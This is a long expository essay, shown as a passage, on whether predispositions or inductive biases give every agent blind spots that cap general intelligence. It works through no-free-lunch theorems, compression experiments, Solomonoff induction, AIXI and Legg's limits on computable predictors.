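# Whether blind spots limit how far general intelligence can scale

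## The argument from blind spots and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. According to the argument from blind spots, it cannot scale without bound, because any thinker, human or machine, must favour some ideas and courses of action before it meets a problem. It will therefore neglect others and miss the answers to some problems. The argument has no canonical text. It draws on learning theory, the mathematical theory of universal agents, the philosophy of mind and a recent public dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists.

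The conclusion matters because some well-known long-term forecasts assume that general ability can keep growing far past the human level. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) broke this reasoning into steps: human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He thought the outcome could end disease and poverty, or end the human race.

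Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits on intelligence, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. A limit that came from having predispositions at all could take effect much earlier. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes a similar limit among the possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion, which could stall because of limitations inherent in the AI that started it. If that ceiling were just above the human level, the future would hold faster and cheaper versions of human thought, but if it were far above, Chalmers' hopes and fears would remain roughly as they were.

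### Agents, problem spaces and blind spots

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses actions or answers in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a program or an organisation. According to the online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, people in organisations come closer to general intelligence than people alone, but institutions have blind spots of their own.

The term *problem space* goes back to Simon and Newell, who in *Human Problem Solving* used it for one solver's own picture of a task, a set of possible states of knowledge to search through. They used *task environment* for the task as an all-knowing observer would describe it. One of their examples is to arrange the pairings in a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants so as to play the fewest matches. A solver who pictures all the possible trees of pairings faces a hopeless search, but one who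 notices that each match eliminates exactly one player sees that every arrangement takes 108 matches.

The argument from blind spots uses "problem space" in a wider sense, to mean the set of problems used to judge an agent. Claims about a problem space mean little until the speaker specifies which problems it contains and how much each one counts. *Coverage* is the share of a problem space that an agent solves within stated limits on time, memory and data. Counted coverage treats all problems equally, while weighted coverage weights each problem by how often it arises.

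A *predisposition* is whatever inclines an agent, before it encounters a problem, towards some hypotheses, concepts or actions over others. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias, or a prior when it is expressed as probabilities. The habit of picturing a tournament as a tree is one example. Another is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a search. Simon and Newell held that heuristics are powerful largely because they let a search examine small, promising regions of a space while ignoring the rest.

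An agent may miss the answer to a problem because it lies in something the agent ignores. A *blind spot* is a set of problems that an agent fails because of its predispositions, though another agent with the same resources could solve them. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game or fail to predict a chaotic system, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* likewise finds limits on what intelligence can do in some domains. Such limits are not blind spots if they affect every agent equally.

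General intelligence comes in degrees. *Universal intelligence* is a stricter notion, defined as performance across all computable environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned it into a formal measure in 2007. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) explains that an agent's score on this measure is a number between zero and one, which is its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones given more weight.

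### A lock with eight codes

Suppose a lock has three switches, each either up or down, so that eight codes are possible. An agent has time to try only three codes, and its predisposition determines which three it tries. The problem space contains eight problems, one for each possible code. The agent solves three, so its counted coverage is 3/8. The other five make up its blind spot, because an agent with the same three tries but a different order could solve any one of them.

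Suppose now that owners have favourite codes. One code opens 50% of the locks in use, another opens 25%, a third opens 15%, and the remaining five open 2% each. An agent that starts with the three favourites has a weighted coverage of 90%, though it knows nothing of the other five codes. Simon and Newell used combination safes to make a similar point. In a fully random space, only exhaustive search will find a particular point, but skilled safecrackers know that real safes are often not fully random.

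| Tries | Order | Counted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | favourites first | 3/8 | 90% |
| 3 | favourites last | 3/8 | 6% |
| 4 | favourites first | 4/8 | 92% |
| 8 | any | 8/8 | 100% |

Changing the order in which codes are tried changes which codes fall in the blind spot, but not how many. A larger budget shrinks the blind spot, until at eight tries it disappears and the predisposition affects only how soon the lock opens.

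The two kinds of coverage differ much more when codes are longer. Twenty switches allow 1,048,576 codes, and three tries cover about three in a million of them. If owners still set 90% of their locks to three favourite codes, an agent that tries those three keeps its weighted coverage of 90%.

### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent needs predispositions to get from finite data to an answer.
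2. A predisposition that helps on some problems hurts on others.
3. So every agent has blind spots.
4. Greater capability does not remove them, because the agent improves itself under the same predispositions.

Therefore general intelligence cannot scale without bound.

Premise 1 rests on the fact that many different rules fit any finite set of observations, so something besides the observations has to choose among them. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for search algorithms, showing that an algorithm without a bias towards its target does no better on average than picking at random. The paper also supports premise 2 by showing that an algorithm's biases towards all possible targets of a given size add up to zero, so gains on some targets are offset by losses on others. Similarly, moving a code into the first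 three tries on the lock pushes another code out. The related no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners perform equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) infers from these theorems that any claim to general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks.

Premise 3 does not quite follow from premises 1 and 2. An agent with eight tries also has a predisposition, yet it opens every lock. The argument also needs the assumption that the agent's budget is too small to try everything. This is surely true for most interesting problems, even small puzzles, so adding the assumption barely weakens the argument. Simon and Newell discuss a puzzle in which nine letters stand for nine digits, with 362,880 possible assignments. By their estimate, trying them at five a minute would take a month. Many people solve it in ten minutes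 or less by working first on the columns that leave the fewest options.

Premise 4 is more doubtful, and the argument needs it to support any conclusion about growth. Raye states it bluntly in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a blog essay in which he credits a fifth of the argument to the AI model Claude Opus 5. He writes that superintelligence "just moves your blind spot". His reason is that a system revising itself cannot fully verify that its successor preserves what mattered in the original. Even if that is so, the successor could still be better without anyone having proved it.

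In the lock example, premise 4 holds if the agent can only change the order in which it tries codes, since it still never reaches five of them. If improvement also brings extra tries, the blind spot shrinks even though the predisposition stays the same. The agent can also notice that one lock in ten stays shut, which is evidence that its list of codes is incomplete. Defending premise 4 therefore requires showing that the original predispositions limit how well the agent can use added resources and learn from its own failures.

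### Three readings of the conclusion

"General intelligence cannot scale without bound" can express at least three claims of very different strength.

The *incompleteness claim* is that every agent fails on some problems. People who fear superintelligence readily accept this about humans. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an entry on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes human intelligence as general but not universal: people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, but they can learn vastly more kinds of things than the chess computer Deep Blue could.

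The *sparse-coverage claim* is that every agent fails on nearly all possible problems. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, proved a result of this type for search. Let *p* be the fraction of the search space that counts as a solution, and let *q* be the required chance of success per try. A given algorithm can reach *q* on at most a fraction *p*/*q* of all possible problems. The lock with eight codes meets this limit exactly. One code in eight opens it, so *p* is 1/8. If the requirement is one success in three tries, *q* is 1/3 and *p*/*q* is 3/8. When solutions are rare and the required chance of success is high, the limit is close to zero.

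Humans seem to be in the same position. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that the human intellect "is not adapted for the large majority of conceivable tasks", such as multiplying ten-digit numbers and planning more than a few years ahead. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds that people would be close to hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine (an idealised computer program) will do.

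All of this is about counted coverage. Montañez correctly stresses that favourable problems are few whatever distribution the real world has. But a few problems can make up most of those that actually occur, just as three codes in a million can open nine locks in ten if most owners choose one of those three. His own results show that an algorithm's expected net gain can be positive if the true distribution leans towards the problems that suit it.

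The *ceiling claim* is that blind spots set a level of capability, on problems that matter, that no agent can exceed. Only such a ceiling would stop an intelligence explosion, and the incompleteness claim does not entail that there is one. Suppose there is an endless list of problems, all of which matter, and a series of agents, each built by the one before. The first agent solves problem 2, the next solves problems 2 and 4, the one after that 2, 4 and 6, and so on forever. Every agent is blind to all the odd-numbered problems, and self-improvement never changes this. Premises 3 and 4 are true of the series, yet for any number of problems, some agent in the series solves more.

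The sparse-coverage claim does not entail a ceiling either. Each agent in the series solves a finite number of problems out of infinitely many, which is as sparse as coverage can get. For a ceiling to exist, either the problems that agents miss must hold back progress on the rest, or the solvable problems that matter must run out.

### What "without bound" can mean

Growth without bound can mean that a better agent is always possible, or that growth eventually leaves no problem unsolved. The endless list fits only the first meaning, and tic-tac-toe fits only the second. *Can Intelligence Explode?* observes that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an agent with an optimal strategy could not behave more intelligently. The agent would have reached a final level of ability because it had no problems left to solve. The incompleteness claim therefore rules out solving every problem, but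 it does not rule out endless improvement.

Whether intelligence seems bounded also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* describes a chess score *I* on which optimal play earns 1. A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 appears to be approaching a limit. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, and they grow without bound as *I* approaches 1. Ord gives a more practical example, in which a system's mean time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Coverage is a share and can never exceed 100%, so the claim that intelligence cannot grow without bound is trivial unless it refers to some other quantity.

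Forecasts of superintelligence do not depend on either kind of unboundedness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that superintelligence is usually defined as exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest, and it holds that errors on particular tasks do not by themselves disprove outstanding general intelligence. Even Raye, who thinks that no agent escapes its blind spots, accepts that intelligence could rise far above the human level. The argument from blind spots would cast doubt on the forecasts only if it established the ceiling claim and also showed that the ceiling is low.

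## Why a learner needs predispositions and what they cost

The online overview *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the reasoning behind premise 1, that a learner needs predispositions, to the philosopher David Hume. Around 1740, Hume argued that experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about anything beyond it. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell applied this idea to computer programs in a short report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*.

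Suppose a program must learn a category from labelled examples, and it considers every possible way of dividing the inputs into members and non-members. Each example rules out the divisions that conflict with it. For any input the program has not seen, each remaining division that counts that input as a member has a counterpart that counts it as a non-member and is otherwise identical. The remaining divisions therefore split exactly in half on that input, however many examples the program has received. The program can repeat the labels it has seen, but to classify anything new it needs a predisposition, which Mitchell calls a *bias*.

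The tie can be hard to believe in practice. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would answer 0, because *f*(*x*) = *x* fits. But the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19 fits just as well, and it gives 9.

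According to statistical learning theory, a learner should choose from a small family of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be a fluke. This advice does not break the tie, because each of the two functions belongs to a family of only 361 functions. The preference for the simpler one must come from something other than the three observations.

### Three inputs and eight functions

The no-free-lunch theorems bear on premise 2 because they apply to learners that have a bias, whereas Mitchell's argument is about a learner with none. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for supervised learning, in which a program learns a function from labelled examples. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner has the same expected error, so any advantage one learner has over another on some targets is exactly offset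 by its disadvantage on others. The result assumes that the average gives every target function equal weight and that error is measured only on inputs absent from the examples.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the labels of inputs 1 and 2 and predicts the label of input 3. One possible rule predicts the shared label if the first two agree, and 0 otherwise.

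| Labels of inputs 1, 2, 3 | Prediction for input 3 | Correct? | Even weights | Skewed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | yes | 12.5% | 40% |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | no | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | yes | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | no | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | yes | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | no | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | no | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | yes | 12.5% | 40% |
| **Share correct** | | 4 of 8 | 50% | 87% |

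The rule, like any other fixed rule, is right on four functions and wrong on four. The functions come in pairs that share their first two labels and differ in the third. A rule gives the same answer for both members of a pair, so it is right about exactly one of them.

If the two constant functions together have 80% of the weight and the other six share the remaining 20%, the rule is right 87% of the time, the best any rule can do with these weights. The rule "always predict 0" stays at 50%, and a learner that always predicts the opposite of the first rule falls to 13%.

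The result also depends on scoring only unseen inputs. If all three inputs counted towards the score, a learner that remembered the two labels it had seen would average 83% even with equal weights, and one that contradicted them would average 17%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that learning theorists usually do score all inputs. Wolpert's theorem covers only predictions on unseen inputs, so learners can still differ in how well they use what they have seen.

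The theorem also depends on how errors are scored. It holds when every wrong answer is penalized equally, but Wolpert (1995) found that some learners do better than others on average when the penalty is the square of the error. In the example above, a learner that always answers ½ has a squared error of ¼, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages ½ under equal weights. The first learner does better by hedging, even though it has no information about the third label.

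### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for programs that search a space for its best point by trying one point at a time. They assume that the space and the set of possible values are finite, and they count only the first try at each point. Averaged over every possible assignment of values to points, all such programs find good values equally often, so one that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that heads downhill.

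Wolpert and Macready note that the result still holds if one averages only over the rearrangements of a single assignment of values. The lock with eight codes is an example, since its eight problems differ only in which code works.

The theorem applies to *black-box* search, where an algorithm learns about a problem only by trying possible solutions. It doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use partial solutions to rule out whole regions without searching them. This seriously limits its use in an argument about all agents, because people and programs often know a good deal about how a problem works before they try anything.

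Algorithms with the same average performance can also carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready say that one algorithm might beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose to it by a little on many. If so, a predisposition that greatly helps a learner on some problems might hurt it only slightly on each of the others, and doing slightly worse on a problem need not mean failing it.

### Whether the world poses all problems equally often

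The obvious reply to the theorems is that they weight all problems equally, while the world does not pose all problems equally often. If it did, a learner that had seen a million 1s in a row would have no reason to expect another 1, so it is hardly surprising that all learners would do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier work by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that a uniform distribution over targets defines a universe in which learning is impossible.

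*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. Wolpert never claimed that it describes the real world. One such result expresses a learner's performance as an *inner product* of two lists. In the three-input case, the first list has a 1 for each function the learner gets right and a 0 for each one it gets wrong, and the second list has the weight of each function. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the learner's score. The learner determines the first list and the world determines the second, so performance depends on how much weight falls on the functions the learner gets right.

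Wolpert responds that unevenness alone does not favour any particular learner. Suppose the two heavily weighted functions were 001 and 110 instead of the constants. The world would be just as uneven, but the rule that scored 87% would score 13%. Wolpert also proves, in a no-free-lunch theorem for distributions, that a learner that does better than another on some distributions must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

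He applies this to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learners on held-out data and keeping the best. He argues that without an assumption about the world, there is no more reason to keep the best learner than the worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has the burden of proof backwards. If he claims that all learners are equivalent, he has to justify the weighting behind that claim, and if he moves to weightings of weightings, he has to justify those too. They also doubt that the universe has an objective probability distribution over learning problems.

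This dispute about justification has limited bearing on the argument from blind spots, which holds only if agents will actually fail. An agent whose predispositions happen to suit the world can succeed even if nobody can prove in advance that it will. Finding out how well real predispositions suit real problems requires measurement.

### Measuring the fit between learners and the world

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) set out to measure it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If all strings were equally likely, compression would almost never help.

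The researchers compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, including the program needed to unpack them. They calculate that the probability of data chosen uniformly at random compressing as far as the reviews did is below 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. When they shuffled the data before compressing it, the files grew to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB, so much of the saving came from the data's order.

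The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning allows any kind of input and makes only the labels random, so the labels matter more than the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used trained neural networks to compress the labels of tabular and image datasets. Most of the labels compressed to well below the size random labels would need.

They then looked for a matching preference in the networks. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. They fed these images to small convolutional networks, which are designed to find local patterns in pictures. Tables have no such patterns, but the networks still predicted the labels well.

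Another experiment measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.

The researchers also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an older language model. They had it generate 100,000 strings of 100 binary digits and measured each string's complexity, which here means roughly the length of the shortest block that can be repeated to produce the string.

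| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Evenly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues take this as evidence that even untrained networks prefer simplicity. The difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is less than 0.4 on a scale that runs to 100. They report a much clearer preference on strings of ten digits. Still, most of the preference in the table came from training on human text, so the experiment is better evidence that networks learn structure from the world than that they start with it.

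The choice of data also calls for some caution, because people collect datasets and build prediction tasks where they expect to find a pattern. The resulting collections are an unrepresentative sample even of real problems. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that their observations hold for all datasets and models.

### Whether every gain has its price

Even if the world's problems share some structure, a learner might have to trade success on one kind for success on another. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, while the larger Swin-B does better on the much bigger ImageNet collection. They blended the outputs of the two networks and added a penalty for relying on the larger one, so that the small network dominated unless the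 data favored the larger one.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| Swin-B | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| Blend | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The blend is nearly as good as the better network on all three tasks. A similar blend with another large network lost about three points on CIFAR-100, so blending can hurt performance. All three tasks involve classifying images, which is a tiny part of any broad problem space. But on these tasks, most of the apparent trade-off came from having to choose one network for everything.

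The blend works because its predisposition favors some hypotheses without ruling out others. A learner that prefers straight lines will still find a curve once it has enough evidence, but one that can represent only straight lines never will. Goldblum and colleagues recommend learners with a very wide range of hypotheses and a mild preference for simple ones. Ebtekar and colleagues note that machine learning has moved in that direction, with convolutional networks overtaking systems that used hand-designed image features, and then largely giving way to designs with even less built-in structure.

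Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are still restricted. Goldblum and colleagues point out that they do a bounded amount of computation on each input, which keeps them from carrying out many simple procedures that would generalise well. More recent models that reason at length before answering loosen this restriction.

### Where the first predisposition comes from

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that researchers have not explained why a preference for simplicity should help in deep learning. Classical theory contains theorems that link the simplicity of a whole family of models to good generalisation. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, but according to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem links this to generalisation.

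Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error, and the limit is tighter for models with short descriptions. However, bounds of this type work for any preference fixed before the data arrive, including a preference for convoluted models. These bounds show that a favoured model's training error is a reliable guide to its error on new data, but whether any favoured model will fit the data depends on the world.

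Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies whether those preferences come from experience or evolution. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day the creatures are given one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all survivors handle those three numbers correctly. But if the population began with every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance.

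They add that real evolution did not begin that way, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones. They propose a general preference for short programs that use whatever information the learner already has, a version of what theorists call the universal prior. This plausibly explains how a useful first predisposition could arise without anyone choosing it, but it still depends on such programs continuing to succeed in the world.

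### What survives of the theorems

Dropping the even weighting of problems is not enough to escape premise 2 altogether. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* shows that, for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such learner does well. This result requires no average over problems, and it is almost exactly the definition of a blind spot.

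Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, that measures error over all inputs, including those the learner has already seen. For any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is some task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, even though another learner would make no errors.

A learner can still face limits when some possibilities are more likely than others. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for distributions with limited *Rényi entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its weight. When this entropy is known to be small, the original theorem no longer applies, but a weaker limit still does.

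Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods need a *model* as well as data. The model is usually a set of candidate rules that somebody thinks suitable for the problem. One common method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples. By a standard result, with a million candidates and 10,000 examples, its expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best candidate, provided that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Picking the candidate with the most errors leads towards the worst one. The choice of method can therefore be soundly justified, even though the choice of model needs a separate justification.

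This distinction weakens the argument that predispositions lead to permanent blind spots. A method combined with any one model will fail somewhere, but the same method may succeed there with a different model. The agent can then overcome a blind spot if it, or someone helping it, can tell that the model is wrong and find a better one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also report a result by the philosopher Gordon Belot that counts against the idea that every gain requires an equal loss. Belot showed that, for several problems of predicting endless sequences, every learner has a better one that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases as well. These problems therefore have no best learner. Like the agents that solve ever more of the even-numbered problems, each successive learner still has blind spots but succeeds everywhere the last one did.

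Premise 1 still holds, but the strict form of premise 2, in which gains and losses cancel out, holds only when the weights are even or have a similar symmetry. Under other weights, how much a predisposition hurts a learner depends on how often each problem occurs. The rule for three inputs fails on the same four functions whatever their weights, but those functions make up half of all problems in the even world and only 13% in the skewed one.

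## Whether a universal learner would have blind spots

The hardest test for premise 3, that every agent has blind spots, is a learner that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. Ray Solomonoff described such a learner for predicting sequences in 1964, and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent that acts in 2000. Both are mathematical ideals with unlimited time and memory, so limited computing power can't explain any blind spots they have.

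### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's learner sees a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. Its hypotheses are all the programs that print such sequences, and a program *l* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*l*). Hutter's first report on his agent, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, explains this weighting with coin flips. Suppose someone feeds random flips, written as 0s and 1s, into a *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The first ten flips match a particular ten-bit program with probability 1/1,024. *Solomonoff's prior* for a string is the probability that the machine's output starts with that string, which is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it.

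Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A program that repeats 01 forever might take 10 bits, and one that prints 01 five times and then only 1s might take 25. The shorter program has 32,768 times the weight, so the learner predicts a 0. If a 1 comes instead, the learner discards the shorter program and keeps the longer one.

Because the learner always predicts the bit with more weight behind it, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so after *m* errors at most 2^(−*m*) is left. But the program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, so if it is *K* bits long, at least 2^(−*K*) always remains. The learner therefore makes at most *K* errors, however long the sequence runs.

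This learner has a strong predisposition but no blind spot on computable sequences. The predisposition affects only how soon it succeeds, as in the lock example when the agent has eight tries. Premise 3 can still hold for agents that a computer could run, or for agents that have to act as well as predict.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter's agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. It considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Before each action, it updates the weights to fit what it has observed, calculates the average future reward of every possible plan, and takes the first step of the best one. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, since it assumes only that its environment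 follows some computable probability distribution.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based their measure of intelligence on this agent. They wanted a scale that could cover people, dogs and robots, and they wanted it to be absolute, whereas IQ only compares a person with a group. Their score for an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

- π is the agent's *policy*, the rule that determines its action after any history of actions and observations.
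- ν is an environment, including the rewards it gives.
- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment.
- V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect in that environment over its lifetime, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Σ means that the products are added up over all computable environments.
- Υ is the resulting score.

AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent earns a higher weighted average across environments, but other agents can earn more than AIXI in some of them.

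Even a universal learner would have blind spots, as an example with two doors shows. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In another, the doors are swapped. The agent chooses once and can't tell beforehand which environment it is in. If the first environment has 60% of the weight and the second has 40%, the best policy is to go left, which scores 0.6. But in the second environment, this agent gets no reward, while one that went right would get the full reward. Since both environments are computable, every agent has a blind spot in one of them, so Premise 3 holds even for AIXI.

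### A sequence that defeats any given program

No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's learner. To apply the prior exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs will eventually print more output and which will run forever without printing any more, and no program can do this in every case. Hutter described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which is limited to programs of length *l* that take time *t* per cycle. It needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle, which is about 10^30 × *t* for programs of just 100 bits.

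Computable predictors have a limit that Solomonoff's learner does not. Legg (2006) proves this limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* with a *diagonal argument*, which constructs an object that differs from a given rule at every step. Let *p* be any program that takes a finite string of bits and predicts the next bit.

1. Run *p* on the empty string and make the first bit of the sequence the opposite of its prediction.
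2. Run *p* on that first bit and make the second bit the opposite of its new prediction.
3. Continue in the same way forever, each time giving *p* the whole sequence so far.

By construction, *p* is wrong at every step. The sequence is computable, because a program can carry out these instructions. That program consists of *p* and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*.

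For example, let *p* predict whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Sequence so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence that defeats this predictor is 101010..., which a child could continue.

A cleverer program that noticed the alternation and changed its method would still have a sequence it fails to predict, because the construction takes into account anything *p* learns from the history it receives. Random guessing helps very little. If *p* predicts with probabilities, the sequence can always continue with the bit that *p* considers less likely, so *p* is right at most about half the time.

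Another predictor could get the sequence right every time by running *p* and reversing its answer, with almost no extra computation. The sequence is therefore a blind spot of *p* rather than a sequence that every predictor gets wrong. The reversed predictor has its own blind spot, and so does any program built to fix it.

Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem because the same construction, applied to it, produces a sequence that no program can print, and such a sequence is outside the problem space. The learner succeeds on every computable sequence only because it is not computable itself.

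### How far computable predictors can reach

Legg also asks how much a computable predictor can learn. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it, and allows unlimited time, memory and data. For any number *n*, he shows how to build a predictor that learns every sequence that a program of at most *n* bits can generate.

The predictor runs all the programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs eventually stop printing, so the predictor needs a rule for when to stop waiting for them. Legg solves this by building in the number of programs that print forever. Once that many programs have printed enough bits, the predictor can ignore the rest. This number takes a little more than *n* bits to write down, so for *n* = 1,000 the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of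 code.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence that *p* fails to learn and that is at most slightly more complex than *p*. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, that sequence must have a complexity above *n*, so the complexity of *p* can't be much below *n*.

Every program leaves some computable sequences unlearned, as the incompleteness claim requires, but on this problem space that sets no ceiling on how much predictors can learn. For each predictor in Legg's series, a later one learns everything the earlier one does and more. Unlike the agents that solve only even-numbered problems, the series also leaves no problem permanently out of reach, because every computable sequence has a program of some finite length, so some predictor in the series learns it.

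The result also gives some support to premise 4, which holds that an agent does not escape its blind spots by improving itself. A program that rewrites its own code using only the sequence it is predicting is still a single program. Its complexity is fixed at the start, which also fixes the largest *n* it can manage. To move up Legg's series, it needs information from another source.

However, the sequences that create this limit are very unusual. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, apart from a finite number of slow bits at the start. Any sequence it misses must therefore keep producing bits that take at least 2^*n* steps. For the 100th bit, that is about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps per second some 40,000 years. Legg describes sequences that only complex programs can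 predict as practically impossible to compute. Few problems that matter to people are likely to have this form.

That short predictor is even slower than the sequences it learns. To predict the 11th bit, it runs about 2,000 programs for about 2,000 steps each, and the work roughly quadruples with each further bit. The diagonal argument is stronger for predictors with a realistic time limit. Legg points out that reversing a bit takes almost no computation, so the sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also fast to compute. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could easily produce it, but the argument doesn't show that such sequences are common when there is no opponent.

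Legg also concludes that, in any consistent formal system of mathematics, once *n* is large enough, no one can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*, even though such predictors exist. He estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. He expects that work on very general predictors will at some point have to rely on experiment. This limit on proof supports Raye's worry that a system cannot fully verify its successor.

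### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent learns only the consequences of the actions it takes. Hutter and Jan Leike, then his student, showed how much this difference matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Their results, which they describe as entirely negative, undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

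Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable policy, such as always playing the first of two slot machines. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call hell. The small remaining share goes to the usual mixture of all computable environments.

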